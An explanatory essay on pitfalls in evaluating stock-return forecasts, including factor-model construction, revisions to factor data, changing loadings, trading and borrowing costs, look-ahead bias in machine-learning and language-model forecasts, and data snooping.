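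Much of the problem comes from how Fama and French build the size factor. Its long side puts a third of the money into small value stocks, although these made up only 2.0% of the market, compared with 3.5% for small growth stocks. Small value stocks also had by far the best returns, so the regression compares small companies with a benchmark that holds too many of the best performers. For a group of companies typical of the Russell 2000, the benchmark had 40% in small value stocks, while the group had 19%. The benchmark outperformed the group, so alpha was negative. Large companies have a negative size loading, which gives their benchmark a short position in small value stocks. This lowers the benchmark's return and makes alpha positive.

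The loadings would adjust for how the factors are built if one size factor and one value factor could explain all the differences in average returns. The two factors can't, because the value effect is much stronger among small companies than among large ones, and a single value factor cannot match both.

The market factor also distorted alpha. Researchers usually took it from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), the standard database of US stock returns. The CRSP index included foreign companies, property trusts and closed-end funds alongside US common stocks. These other securities had an alpha of −4.01% a year and pulled the index about 0.23 percentage points a year below US common stocks. A manager who simply held US common stocks therefore appeared to have a little skill.

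Cremers and colleagues proposed limiting the market factor to US common stocks and weighting the parts of the size factor by market value. The first change lowered the S&P 500's alpha from 0.82% to 0.59%, and the second lowered it to 0.33%, which is not statistically significant. The Russell 2000 still had a significant alpha of −1.62%. At least half of its original negative alpha came from June and July, around the index's annual update. Traders buy stocks that are about to join, so the index adds them at inflated prices.

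Another proposal was to build the factors from the indices themselves, such as the Russell 2000 minus the S&P 500 for size. Cremers and colleagues used past data to match mutual funds with benchmarks, then measured the gap between each fund's later returns and its benchmark's. The annual standard deviation of that gap was 6.15% with four index factors and about 6.4% with the Carhart model. The improvement is modest, but the choice of model can reverse a conclusion. Under the Carhart model, managers of small-company funds appeared to do 2.13 points a year worse than managers of large-company funds, but under all of the alternative models they appeared to do better.

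The factors on French's website, which most researchers use, include one of these repairs. The market factor has contained only US common stocks since a revision in December 2012, according to the Fama-French Data Library's *Current Research Returns*. But the size factor still gives its three small portfolios equal weight, as the library's *Description of Fama/French Factors* shows for data up to August 2026.

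### Factor returns that change after the fact

Another weakness of the published factors is that their past returns change, so two researchers who study the same months can get different alphas because they downloaded the factors in different years. In *Noisy Factors?*, Akey, Robertson and Simutin (2026) compared archived versions of the three Fama-French factors. In the 2024 draft, they report that 98% of the value factor's monthly returns since 1964 differed between the 2005 and 2006 versions, by an average of 0.18 percentage points. The value factor's average return from 1926 to 2005 was 0.41% a month in the 2005 version and 0.45% in the 2022 version.

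To find out why, they wrote their own program for building the factors and ran it on archived copies of the raw data from 2010 and 2022. Since the program was the same each time, only data corrections could change its output. These corrections explained 42–49% of the variation in the changes to French's factors before 1964, but almost none after that. The later changes must therefore come mostly from changes in method. For example, in 2016 the website stopped adding deferred taxes to book equity for financial years from 1993 onwards. A change like this can move companies between the value and growth groups in data that are decades old.

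How much alpha changes between versions of the factors depends on the portfolio and the length of the sample. Akey and colleagues estimated mutual funds' alphas from one year of monthly returns. Switching from the 2010 to the 2022 version of the factors changed more than half of the alphas by over one percentage point a year. When they used factors from their own fixed program, 0.24% of the alphas changed by that much.

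Long-short portfolios with decades of data were much less sensitive to the version of the factors. Akey and colleagues calculated the alphas of 549 published strategies with 18 versions. The gap between a strategy's highest and lowest t-statistic averaged about 0.15 and was never more than 0.57. Of the 61 strategies with a t-statistic between 2.0 and 2.5 in at least one version, 17 fell below 2 in another. Strategies with t-statistics above 2.5 were rarely affected. The smallest significant t-statistic among Gu and colleagues' value-weighted alphas is 2.76, so such revisions would probably not make any of their significant alphas insignificant, although their six-factor model has more series that can change.

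Akey and colleagues found that newer versions of the factors do not consistently explain returns better than older ones. The revisions did improve the record of value investing since 1993. This attracted attention because employees of Dimensional Fund Advisors, an asset manager known for value funds, have produced the data since 2003. Fama and French, who both work with the firm, first publicly acknowledged this arrangement in 2023.

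They did so in *Production of U.S. Rm-Rf, SMB, and HML* (2023), their reply to the critics. According to Financial Advisor, they calculate that all the changes since 2002 raised the average value premium by only 0.03 percentage points a month, mostly because CRSP corrected its share counts for the years before 1947. The changes also slightly lowered the size premium, which does not help Dimensional, because it also sells small-company funds. Fama wrote in an email that the critics' results were "not surprising for those with experience in asset pricing research".

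The two accounts are compatible, because corrections to very old data can account for most of the change in an average that starts in 1926, while changes of method account for most of the revisions after 1964. A small change in the long-run average is reassuring for a study that covers several decades, but the revisions could still have a large effect on the results for one fund in one year. Researchers can guard against this with little effort by reporting when they downloaded the factors and repeating the regression with an older version.

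CRSP's own returns also changed when it retired its old data format in January 2025. The old format assumed that investors reinvest dividends at the end of the month, while the new one assumes that they reinvest on the day the stock starts trading without the dividend. Schwarz, Walter and Weiss (2026), in *Rewriting CRSP's History*, found that the switch altered 9.6% of monthly stock returns by at least 0.01 percentage points. They also compared thousands of versions of 68 portfolio sorts. About 11% of the monthly spreads changed by more than 0.10 points, but the errors mostly cancelled over time. Average spreads changed by about 0.003 points, and only 0.5% of them gained or lost significance at the 5% level.

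Tests of whether a spread behaves differently in recessions, which can be used to distinguish risk from mispricing, were sometimes more fragile. When companies were sorted by the share of their capital in real estate, the t-statistic of the recession effect fell from 2.00 to 1.82 in one common design.

### When loadings change over time

The standard regression gives a portfolio one constant loading on each factor. A forecast portfolio can replace many of its stocks every month, so its true loadings may change a lot. For example, after a strong year for the market, recent winners tend to be stocks that react strongly to market movements, so a portfolio that favours winners will have a high market loading. After a crash, the winners are more often defensive stocks, so the loading falls.

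Suppose that a spread depends on one factor and has no alpha in any month:

$$S_{t+1} = \beta_t F_{t+1} + e_{t+1}$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the loading when the portfolio is formed and $F_{t+1}$ is the factor's return over the next month. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

$$E[S] = E[\beta]\,E[F] + \text{cov}(\beta_t, F_{t+1})$$

A regression with a constant loading $b$ calculates alpha as $E[S] - b\,E[F]$. If $b$ is close to the average loading, this leaves

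$$\alpha \approx \text{cov}(\beta_t, F_{t+1})$$

Alpha will be positive if the loading tends to be high just before the factor does well.

Suppose the spread's market loading is 0.5 in half of all months and −0.5 in the other half. The market's expected excess return is 0.9% in the months with the positive loading and 0.3% in the others. The spread's expected return is then 0.5 × 0.9% = 0.45% in the positive-loading months and −0.5 × 0.3% = −0.15% in the others, for an average of 0.15%. If the market is equally volatile throughout, the estimated loading in the regression is almost exactly zero, and nearly all of the 0.15% appears as alpha. This alpha comes from timing the market, perhaps by accident, and not from picking stocks.

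The constant loading can also differ from the average loading, because volatile months have more influence on a regression. If the portfolio has a low loading in volatile months, $b$ will be too low and alpha too high. Gormsen and Jensen (2024), in *Conditional Risk*, account for both effects. In the notation used here, their result is

$$\alpha \approx \text{cov}(\beta_t, E_t[F_{t+1}]) - \frac{E[F]}{\sigma^2}\,\text{cov}(\beta_t, \sigma_t^2)$$

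where $E_t[F_{t+1}]$ is the factor's expected return given what is known in month $t$, $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance given the same information, and $\sigma^2$ is its overall variance.

Lewellen and Nagel (2003), in *The Conditional CAPM does not Explain Asset-Pricing Anomalies*, argued that this bias is usually far too small to explain large alphas. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If the loading has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the market's expected monthly return has one of 0.5%, the covariance term in the bias is at most 0.15% a month, and it reaches that only if the two are perfectly correlated. Lewellen and Nagel also ran separate regressions over short windows, which require the loadings to be stable only within each window, and the alphas of value and momentum strategies remained large.

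By the same arithmetic, NN4's market loading would need a standard deviation of about 3.5 to produce an alpha of 1.76% a month through market timing alone. That is impossible if the beta of each leg stays between 0.5 and 2, because the spread's loading must then stay between -1.5 and 1.5. But the other five factors could each add a bias, so changing loadings might still account for part of the alpha.

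Gormsen and Jensen think the bias is larger than Lewellen and Nagel argue. Newer estimates of the market's expected return vary a lot over short periods, and expected return and variance don't move together closely enough for the two effects to cancel. They calculate that the combined bias could in theory reach five percentage points a year. In US data from 1964 to 2022, adjusting for it removed about 1.25 points, or 27%, of the value factor's annual alpha relative to the market. After 1996, the adjustment generally removed about two points a year from the alphas of the major factors, including almost all of value's and about 30% of momentum's.

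Even so, changing market loadings could not explain the returns of the major factors together, which supports Lewellen and Nagel's main conclusion. Two percentage points a year is about 0.17% a month, which is a tenth of NN4's alpha but more than two-fifths of the three-variable regression's. The correction therefore matters most for strategies with modest alphas.

A researcher can test for the problem by letting the loading depend on something known when the portfolio is formed:

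$$S_{t+1} = \alpha + (b_0 + b_1 z_t)\,F_{t+1} + e_{t+1}$$

For a forecast portfolio, a natural choice of $z_t$ is the loading implied by its current holdings. To calculate it, the researcher estimates each stock's loading from earlier returns, averages these within each leg using the portfolio's weights, and subtracts the short leg's average from the long leg's. If alpha hardly changes when the regression includes $z_t$, changing loadings probably don't explain it.

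### Should the model include momentum?

Adding a factor changes what alpha measures. Without a momentum factor, alpha shows whether a forecast earned more than its exposure to the market, size and value would predict. Once momentum is included, alpha also shows whether the forecast earned more than a simple bet on recent winners would have. For the invented strategy with a momentum loading of 0.80, dropping the momentum factor would raise alpha from 0.63% to about 1.11% a month if the other loadings stayed the same.

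Both regressions can be right, because they serve different purposes. Cremers and colleagues distinguish between pricing models and benchmark models. A pricing model should explain expected returns as simply as possible, and in theory its factors represent risks that investors are paid to bear. Researchers disagree about whether momentum is such a risk. A benchmark model should measure what a strategy adds to a passive alternative, so it can include any well-known pattern, whether or not it reflects risk. It can even include factors with no average return, such as an industry portfolio, because they make the estimate of alpha more precise.

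For a forecast that uses past returns, the more interesting question is usually whether its alpha survives a benchmark that includes momentum, since investors can get momentum without a neural network. But momentum was not well known until 1993, and a model that found it in 1987 would have been valuable at the time. Controlling for momentum throughout the test period uses hindsight to deny the model credit for that discovery. This objection is weaker when the researchers gave the model momentum as a predictor because they had read the later literature.

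A zero alpha after adding momentum would show only that the forecast's average profit matched what its factor exposures would have earned, before trading costs. The forecast could still be useful, and its profits might not be a reward for risk. Adding factors can even remove alpha by definition, as it would if the forecast portfolio itself were one of the factors.

Leaving out an obvious factor is the more common danger. The forecasts from Gu and colleagues' models rely partly on short-term reversal, the tendency of last month's losers to rebound. None of the six factors in their regression measures this pattern, because the momentum factor skips the most recent month and the other five measure different things. The Fama-French Data Library also publishes a short-term reversal factor. An investor might therefore have earned some of NN4's 1.76% just by sorting stocks on last month's return,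 and adding the reversal factor to the regression would help show how much.

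## Could an investor have earned the return?

A backtested spread is a hypothetical profit. To earn it, an investor would have had to pay for every trade, borrow the shares in the short leg and hold the portfolio through its losing months. The forecasts would also have had to use only what people knew at the time. *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?* points out that Gu and colleagues did not consider trading costs and used all 94 characteristics at every date, whether or not they were known at the time.

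### Turnover and the bid-ask spread

Turnover measures how much of a portfolio an investor has to trade each month. For one leg of a spread, Gu and colleagues' formula becomes

$$\tau = \sum_i \left| w_{i,t+1} - \frac{w_{i,t}(1+r_{i,t+1})}{\sum_j w_{j,t}(1+r_{j,t+1})} \right|$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is a stock's weight at the start of the month and $w_{i,t+1}$ is its weight in the next month's portfolio. The fraction is the weight the stock has drifted to in the meantime, since stocks that go up become a larger share of the leg. The investor only has to trade the difference. If the new leg has no stocks in common with the old one, the investor sells 100% and buys 100%, so turnover is 200%.

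The neural networks in the study had turnover of 110% to 130% a month. This seems to be an average of the two legs, because a spread based on last month's return, which replaces almost all its stocks every month, has turnover of 172.6%. If so, the networks replaced 55% to 65% of each leg every month. A spread based on company size had turnover of 22.9%.

The most basic cost of a trade is half the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which dealers buy and the price at which they sell. If the quotes are $49.95 and $50.05, a buyer pays 5 cents more than the $50 midpoint and a seller gets 5 cents less, so each trade costs 0.10%. Many trades happen inside the quotes, so researchers often use the effective spread, which is based on actual trade prices.

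Let $c$ be the cost per dollar traded. Each leg trades $\tau$ dollars for every dollar in it, and there are two legs, so the monthly charge is

$$C = 2\,\tau\,c$$

With turnover of 110% to 130% and a cost of 0.10%, the charge is 0.22% to 0.26% a month. With a cost of 0.50%, the charge would be 1.1% to 1.3% a month. The table applies the formula to six of the value-weighted spreads. The last column shows the cost per dollar traded at which the profit falls to zero.

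| Model | Average spread | Turnover | Spread left if trades cost 0.30% | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 0.94% | 58% | 0.59% | 0.81% |
| Elastic net | 0.60% | 152% | −0.31% | 0.20% |
| Principal components regression | 1.22% | 126% | 0.46% | 0.48% |
| Random forest | 1.62% | 134% | 0.82% | 0.61% |
| Boosted trees | 0.99% | 144% | 0.13% | 0.34% |
| NN4 | 2.26% | 127% | 1.50% | 0.89% |

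NN4 ranks first both before and after trading costs, but costs change the order of the other models. The three-variable regression trades less than half as much as the other models, so it can withstand trading costs almost as high as NN4 can. Boosted trees earn slightly more than the regression before costs but far less after them.

No single trading cost fits the whole test period. Until 1997, US exchanges mostly quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the gap between bid and ask was usually at least 12.5 cents. Half that gap, the cost of one trade, is 0.31% of the price of a $20 stock. Exchanges have quoted in cents since 2001, and trading has become much cheaper. Costs also differ widely between stocks. A stock quoted at $0.98 and $1.02 costs 2% per trade. If every stock in NN4's equal-weighted portfolio cost that much, trading would cost 4.6% a month, more than the entire 3.33% return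 spread.

Researchers disagree about how much professional investors pay to trade. *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs* (Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet, 2023) reviews the debate. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov estimated costs of 0.20% to 0.57% a month for strategies with moderate turnover, while Andrea Frazzini, Ronen Israel and Tobias Moskowitz argued that institutions pay much less than the effective spreads imply. A large purchase also pushes the price up before it is complete, so a strategy that is profitable with $1 million may not be profitable with $1 billion.

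### Fees for borrowing shares

A short seller pays the lender of the shares a fee for every day the position is open. Trading less often reduces the bid-ask cost but not this fee. The fee is tiny for most large companies, but it can be high for stocks that many people want to short, which are often the ones a forecasting model puts in its bottom group. Lenders can also demand their shares back at an inconvenient time, and some stocks have no shares available to borrow.

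Muravyev and colleagues collected fees from July 2006 onwards and applied them to 162 published strategies. They left out microcaps and weighted the remaining stocks equally. Before fees, the strategies earned an average of 0.15% a month more than comparable stocks, with the profit coming from the short leg. After fees they earned −0.02%. (A later abstract of *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs* has 0.14% and −0.01%.)

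Without the small group of stocks that were expensive to borrow, the strategies earned almost nothing even before fees. Stocks with a fee above 1% a year made up only 12% of the monthly observations, but 22% among the stocks to be shorted. Drechsler and Drechsler found in 2016 that eight strategies were still profitable after fees, but Muravyev and colleagues point out that this study used the fees lenders receive. Short sellers pay more than that because brokers add a markup.

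These strategies had much smaller profits than NN4, so the result does not apply directly to it. Muravyev and colleagues examined five famous strategies closely, and the monthly profit of one that shorts volatile stocks fell from 0.49% to −0.03%, a loss of 0.52 percentage points. The same loss would remove less than a quarter of NN4's spread, but it would turn the three-variable regression's alpha of 0.39% negative.

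### Drawdowns

Average returns also hide the losses along the way. A drawdown is the fall from a previous peak to a later low, and Gu and colleagues define the maximum drawdown as

$$MaxDD = \max_{t_1 \le t_2}\,(Y_{t_1} - Y_{t_2})$$

where $Y_t$ is the cumulative log return up to month $t$. Value-weighted NN4 had a maximum drawdown of 51.8%. Because the formula uses logs, this corresponds to an ordinary loss of $1 - e^{-0.518}$, or about 40%. At its average return, the strategy would need about two years to get back to its peak.

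In its worst month, NN4 lost 33%, more than five standard deviations below its average monthly return. A normal distribution would practically never produce such a month, so the Sharpe ratio understates the risk. The backtest assumes that the investor kept the positions, but brokers demand more collateral after losses, and an investor who had borrowed heavily might have had to close them at a large loss.

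The three-variable regression did worse, with a maximum drawdown of 69.6%. The equal-weighted NN4 portfolio had a maximum drawdown of only 14.7%, but holding it means trading many tiny stocks.

### Nine models after costs

Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, estimated the returns investors could realistically expect from such strategies. They trained nine models on up to 320 published predictors: a linear regression, an elastic net, four ordinary neural networks, two LSTMs and an average of those six networks. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes data in sequence and carries information forward from earlier steps.

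They started with a typical academic backtest, which began in 2000, used every predictor from the start and ignored costs. Then they made it more realistic one step at a time. These are the average losses across the nine models:

| Step | Loss in monthly return (percentage points) | Loss in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Use only predictors already published | 0.46 | 26% |
| Start the test in 2005 | 0.34 | 11% |
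| Subtract trading costs | 0.23 | 15% |

Performance fell by about 57% on average. The one-layer LSTM lost 23% and the two-layer ordinary network lost 92%. The size of each effect depends partly on the order of the steps, since costs take a larger share of a profit that has already shrunk. (The paper's conclusion names the later start as the most damaging step, but the figures above put the published-only restriction first on both measures.)

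Trading costs were only 0.19% to 0.27% a month, even though turnover was 122% to 140%. By the formula above, that is roughly 0.09% per dollar traded, which is plausible for value-weighted portfolios when trading was cheap. In an earlier draft, Azevedo and colleagues report that six of the nine strategies still had significant returns after costs, from 0.64% a month for the elastic net to 1.42% for the one-layer LSTM. In the newer version, the LSTM earned 1.39%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.84. Most of the other strategies did not beat the market's Sharpe ratio over the same years.

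Much of the LSTMs' lead comes from 2009, when they completely avoided a severe drawdown that hit every other strategy except the average of the networks. They relied less on recent price trends, so they may have been hurt less by that year's sudden rebound in losing stocks. But the 17-year test contains only one such crisis, so it is weak evidence that they would avoid the next one.

Slower trading did not help much, apparently because the forecasts lose value quickly. Azevedo and colleagues tried holding stocks for up to four months, sorting them into fifths instead of tenths, and leaving out stocks that were small or expensive to trade. They also tried a rule that buys a stock when it enters the top tenth and sells it only when it drops out of the top fifth. Nearly all of these changes lowered returns by more than they lowered costs. Only a two-month holding period improved the average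 result, by 0.07 points a month.

### Alpha net of costs

Subtracting trading costs from a strategy's returns but not from the factor returns in the regression is unfair to the strategy, because the factors are also portfolios that cost money to trade. Using net factor returns creates a different problem when a loading is negative. An investor who shorts a factor still pays trading costs, but the regression counts those costs as income.

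Novy-Marx and Velikov solved this in 2016 with a generalised alpha. Let $P_F$ be the return on the best portfolio an investor can build from the factors alone, after paying for all trades, and let $P_{F,S}$ be the return on the best portfolio when the strategy is also available. If the strategy has a weight of $w_S$ in the second portfolio, the regression is

$$\frac{P_{F,S}}{w_S} = \alpha^* + \beta\,P_F + e$$

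The "best" portfolio is the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. Dividing by $w_S$ gives the gain per dollar invested in the strategy. If the best portfolio leaves the strategy out, the generalised alpha $\alpha^*$ is zero. When trading is free, $\alpha^*$ equals the ordinary alpha.

All nine strategies had positive generalised alphas relative to the five Fama-French factors plus momentum, and five of the alphas were significant. The one-layer LSTM had an alpha of 1.18% a month (t-statistic 3.02), and the two-layer LSTM had 1.26% (t-statistic 3.24). An ordinary three-layer network had 0.69%. Adding the two-layer LSTM to the factors would have raised the best attainable Sharpe ratio from 1.15 to 1.42, although an investor would have needed hindsight to choose the weights.

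These costs include only the bid-ask spread. In *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov put borrowing fees at roughly 0.10% to 0.20% a month. That exceeds the 0.04% they expect the average single-predictor strategy to earn after trading costs, but it would leave most of the LSTMs' profit.

### Profits from stocks that are hard to trade

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) are more pessimistic in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*. They found that strategies based on deep learning earn much of their profit from stocks that are hard to trade and in periods when mispricing is hard to exploit. Leaving out microcaps, financially distressed companies or months of high market volatility reduced the profits considerably, and trading costs reduced them further.

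An article from CUHK Business School gives figures from an earlier stage of the research. The payoff fell by 62% when microcaps were excluded, by 68% without companies that had no credit rating, and by 80% without distressed companies around the time of a rating downgrade. These stocks have wide bid-ask spreads and high borrowing fees, so an estimate based on the trading costs of an average stock would understate the strategy's costs.

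Azevedo and colleagues differ from Avramov and colleagues mainly in which stocks and years they emphasise, although they describe their conclusion as in stark contrast. They accept that the models favour stocks that have been hard to trade, but argue that with value weighting and the fall in trading costs, the strategies still make a profit. Avramov and colleagues also found that deep-learning strategies were profitable in recent years, and in long positions, which require no borrowed shares.

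Gu and colleagues have some evidence that their models do not depend on tiny companies. NN4's monthly R-squared was 0.67% for the 1,000 largest stocks, compared with 0.39% for all stocks. But part of the 0.67% may come from predicting moves in the whole market, so it doesn't show that the model is good at choosing between large stocks.

The case for complicated models may be weaker than the case for forecasting in general. Larry Swedroe, who writes about investment research, describes a study that used 94 characteristics and data from 1963 to 2021. In a standard backtest, allowing non-linear relationships added about 1% a month. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers left out microcaps and used only predictors that were public at the time.

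### Predictors that nobody had published yet

The investment factor relies on the low returns of companies whose assets grow quickly, a pattern that Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill published in 2008. Investors probably could not have singled out asset growth before then, as *Real Time ML* (2024) points out, but Gu and colleagues' models used it as one of their predictors from 1987.

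One remedy is to add each predictor only after it is published. Azevedo and colleagues did this, which gave their models 137 predictors in 2005 and 320 by 2016. The resulting loss of 0.46 points a month is close to the 0.52 points that Chen and colleagues found with different models. The restriction may be too strict, however. Funds have good reason to keep profitable patterns secret, so some investors probably knew of these predictors before they appeared in journals.

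In *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals* (2025), the published version of the 2022 study, Li, Rossi and colleagues built signals directly from company accounts instead of relying on journals. They applied 76 transformations, such as changes and ratios, to each of 240 accounting items. After dropping meaningless and duplicate combinations, they had 18,113 signals. Most are presumably useless, and the model had to find the good ones by itself. They trained boosted trees to predict returns over the next year, re-formed the portfolios once a year, and tested them from 1987 to 2019.

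The table compares average monthly returns, with annualised Sharpe ratios in brackets. The first three rows are all boosted trees.

| Inputs | Equal-weighted | Value-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 18,113 accounting signals | 0.95% (1.02) | 0.40% (0.30) |
| 120 past monthly returns | 1.81% (1.77) | 0.98% (0.66) |
| Gu and colleagues' 920 predictors | 2.14% (1.73) | 0.99% (0.81) |
| Simple ranking of the accounting signals | (1.60) | (1.17) |

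With the uncurated accounting signals, boosted trees earned less than half as much as Gu and colleagues' version. The value-weighted result is especially fragile. Its reported t-statistic is 2.34, but a Sharpe ratio of 0.30 over 33 years would normally imply about 1.7.

Li and colleagues checked that their program was not the problem by running it on two collections of published predictors. The resulting equal-weighted portfolios earned over 3.5% a month with one collection and 5.14% with the other. The choice of inputs therefore made a large difference.

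Hindsight is probably not the only reason for the gap. Gu and colleagues' predictors included past returns and updated every month, while the accounting signals updated once a year. When Li and colleagues gave boosted trees only each stock's last 120 monthly returns, the value-weighted spread was almost the same as in Gu and colleagues' study. Investors could have looked up past prices without any published research. But the strategies based on past returns consistently lost money after trading costs, while those based on accounting signals earned less before costs but made a profit after them.

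The last row of the table is more encouraging for investors. Li and colleagues built an ordinary long-short portfolio for each signal. Every year they ranked these portfolios by the t-statistics of their past alphas, bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. This crude method had much higher Sharpe ratios than boosted trees with the same signals. A likely reason is that it uses about 1,800 signals on each side, so mistakes about single signals cancel out. A tree has to pick particular signals to split on, and can easily pick ones that did well by chance.

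Li and colleagues conclude that getting the most out of machine learning requires some human structure. That structure can itself involve hindsight, since the ranking method comes from a 2017 paper. They also acknowledge that investors in the 1980s and 1990s might not have had the algorithms or the computing power for boosted trees. Researchers can limit the predictors to those known by a date such as 1987, but they can't easily keep what they have learned since then from influencing their other choices.

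### Language models that have read about the outcome

Hindsight is harder to remove from a large language model. Researchers often ask one whether a news headline is good or bad for a company's stock, then test its answers against past returns. If the model's training text includes later articles about the same event, its answers may reflect what happened after the headline appeared.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an example. On 28 July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the stock went up or down, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The model put a probability of 0.9999 on "up".

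Their test for memory uses the same question for every company and date. The sum of the probabilities on "up" and "down" measures how strongly the model seems to recall the day. Call this $M$, and let $F$ be the model's ordinary forecast from the headline (1 for good, 0 for neutral, −1 for bad). The regression is

$$r_{i,t+1} = a + b\,F_{i,t} + c\,M_{i,t+1} + d\,(F_{i,t} \times M_{i,t+1}) + e_{i,t+1}$$

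If $d$ is positive, the forecasts work better on days the model seems to recall, which suggests that memory contributes to them. Gao and colleagues found a clearly positive $d$. On average, a one-step improvement in the forecast went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When $M$ was one standard deviation higher, the effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. The answers to the memory question also predicted returns by themselves, with a t-statistic of 3.53, although the question contained no news.

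The measure of recall drops almost to zero right after the model's training data end in December 2023, as it should if it measures memory. The coefficient $d$ is also insignificant in 2024, but this is less informative than it looks, because $M$ is then close to zero for every stock and varies too little to estimate $d$ well. Before the cutoff, the companies a model recalls best are presumably those with the most press coverage, and their stocks may react differently to headlines anyway. The test is a good warning sign, but it can't be used to estimate how much profit would remain without the memory.

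Several remedies try to remove the memory:

- Hiding company names and dates takes away the most obvious cues, but Gao and colleagues note that subtler ones remain. They cite earlier work in which models went on reproducing past figures even after researchers masked the text or told them to ignore later information.
- Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, train two small models, one on the text to forget and one on the text to keep. The difference between their outputs then adjusts the probabilities of a large model as it writes.
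- Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, prompt a model to recall the outcome without any financial data, and subtract that recall from its normal answer. With five models and five very large companies, the biggest average reduction in a model's 2010–2020 returns was 67.1%.

With the last two methods, nobody knows what the large model would have predicted without the later text, so it is hard to tell whether the correction was too weak or too strong.

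Testing only on dates after the training data end avoids the problem entirely, but the samples are short. The live test of the AI agent that rated Russell 1000 companies, for instance, lasted less than a year. Over one year, a strategy needs an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.96 to reach a t-statistic of 1.96.

### Models trained only on earlier text

A cleaner solution is to train a separate model for each year on text from that year or earlier. Merchant and Levy doubt that anyone could afford this for the most capable models, and much of the text that such models need is recent. But it is feasible for small models. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers also used only text available by each model's cutoff to build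 the instruction examples that train it to answer questions.

They then used 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 to compare forecasts with and without later data. In the version without later data, the model for each year classified the following year's headlines. In the version with later data, the 2024 model classified all of them. Every day, an equal-weighted portfolio bought the stocks with good news and shorted those with bad news. Yan and colleagues did the same with two other families of dated models, PIT and ChronoGPT. These are the daily five-factor alphas, with t-statistics in brackets:

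| Model | Without later data | With later data |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, with instruction training | 0.72% (10.09) | 1.03% (10.37) |
| DatedGPT, basic | 0.09% (2.48) | 0.24% (3.94) |
| PIT, with instruction training | 0.12% (2.74) | 0.39% (4.60) |
| PIT, basic | 0.56% (10.16) | 0.90% (11.52) |
| ChronoGPT, with instruction training | 0.13% (2.09) | 0.32% (2.52) |
| ChronoGPT, basic | 0.00% (0.54) | 0.00% (0.43) |

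Later data raised the alpha of the best DatedGPT model by 43% and that of the basic PIT model by 61%. The basic ChronoGPT model was the exception, but it had no useful forecasts to inflate. The Sharpe ratios changed much less, from 3.20 to 3.65 for DatedGPT and from 3.37 to 3.52 for PIT, because the portfolios with later data were also more volatile. So a researcher who looked only at alpha would overestimate how much the later data helped.

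To test the difference, Yan and colleagues regressed returns on the dated model's forecast and on the gap between the two forecasts. For DatedGPT, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap went with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher (t-statistic 10.65). They interpret this as the gain from look-ahead bias. However, the gap might predict returns without any memory of outcomes if the 2024 model is simply better at reading headlines. Yan and colleagues think this unlikely, since all the models had the same amount of training text and the PIT models' performance was stable after 2014. Still, DatedGPT's average score on general language tests rose from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model.

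Even if the alpha of 0.72% a day (about 180% a year) is estimated correctly, an investor might not have earned it. The news is about different companies each day, so the strategy may have to replace nearly all its holdings daily. With turnover of 200% in each of the two legs, the daily charge is four times the cost per dollar traded, so a cost of 0.18% would eliminate the alpha. Trading costs for the value-weighted portfolios of Azevedo and colleagues were about half that, but an equal-weighted portfolio has more of its money in small stocks, for which 0.18% would be a low cost.

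## Why does the best of many models look good by chance?

The best of many models looks good partly because every measured return mixes skill with luck, and picking the highest return favours models that were lucky. This problem is called data snooping, which means using the same data both to choose among trials and to judge the chosen one. A trial is any model, specification or strategy that someone tests on the data, whether or not they report it. The econometrician Halbert White traces the concern back to Alfred Cowles, who in 1933 used simulations to check whether investment advisers did better than chance.

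### False positives add up

When a model is worthless, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. With twelve worthless models and independent results, the chance that all twelve tests find nothing is 0.95¹², or 54%. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

With 100 tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%. Half of these false positives are significant losses. If only significant profits count, the chance with twelve tests is 26%, but a researcher can turn a loss into a profit by swapping the long and short legs.

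*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a fraud that works the same way. Suppose a manager emails 10,240 people, telling half that the stock market will rise next month and half that it will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, and they don't know about the other 10,230.

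### The expected best of many worthless strategies

Suppose $N$ independent strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, are tested on $y$ years of data. Their t-statistics roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and each strategy's measured annualised Sharpe ratio is its t-statistic divided by $\sqrt{y}$. The expected Sharpe ratio of the luckiest strategy is therefore the expected highest t-statistic divided by $\sqrt{y}$.

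On average, $N[1-\Phi(x)]$ of the strategies have a t-statistic above $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This number equals one at

$$a = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Beyond $a$ it falls roughly exponentially. Let $b$ be the distance over which it falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.718), so that $a + b = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/(Ne))$. The expected number of strategies above $x$ is then about $e^{-(x-a)/b}$. When $N$ is large, the actual number follows approximately a Poisson distribution, so the chance that no strategy is above $x$ is

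$$P(\max \le x) \approx \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-a)/b}\right)$$

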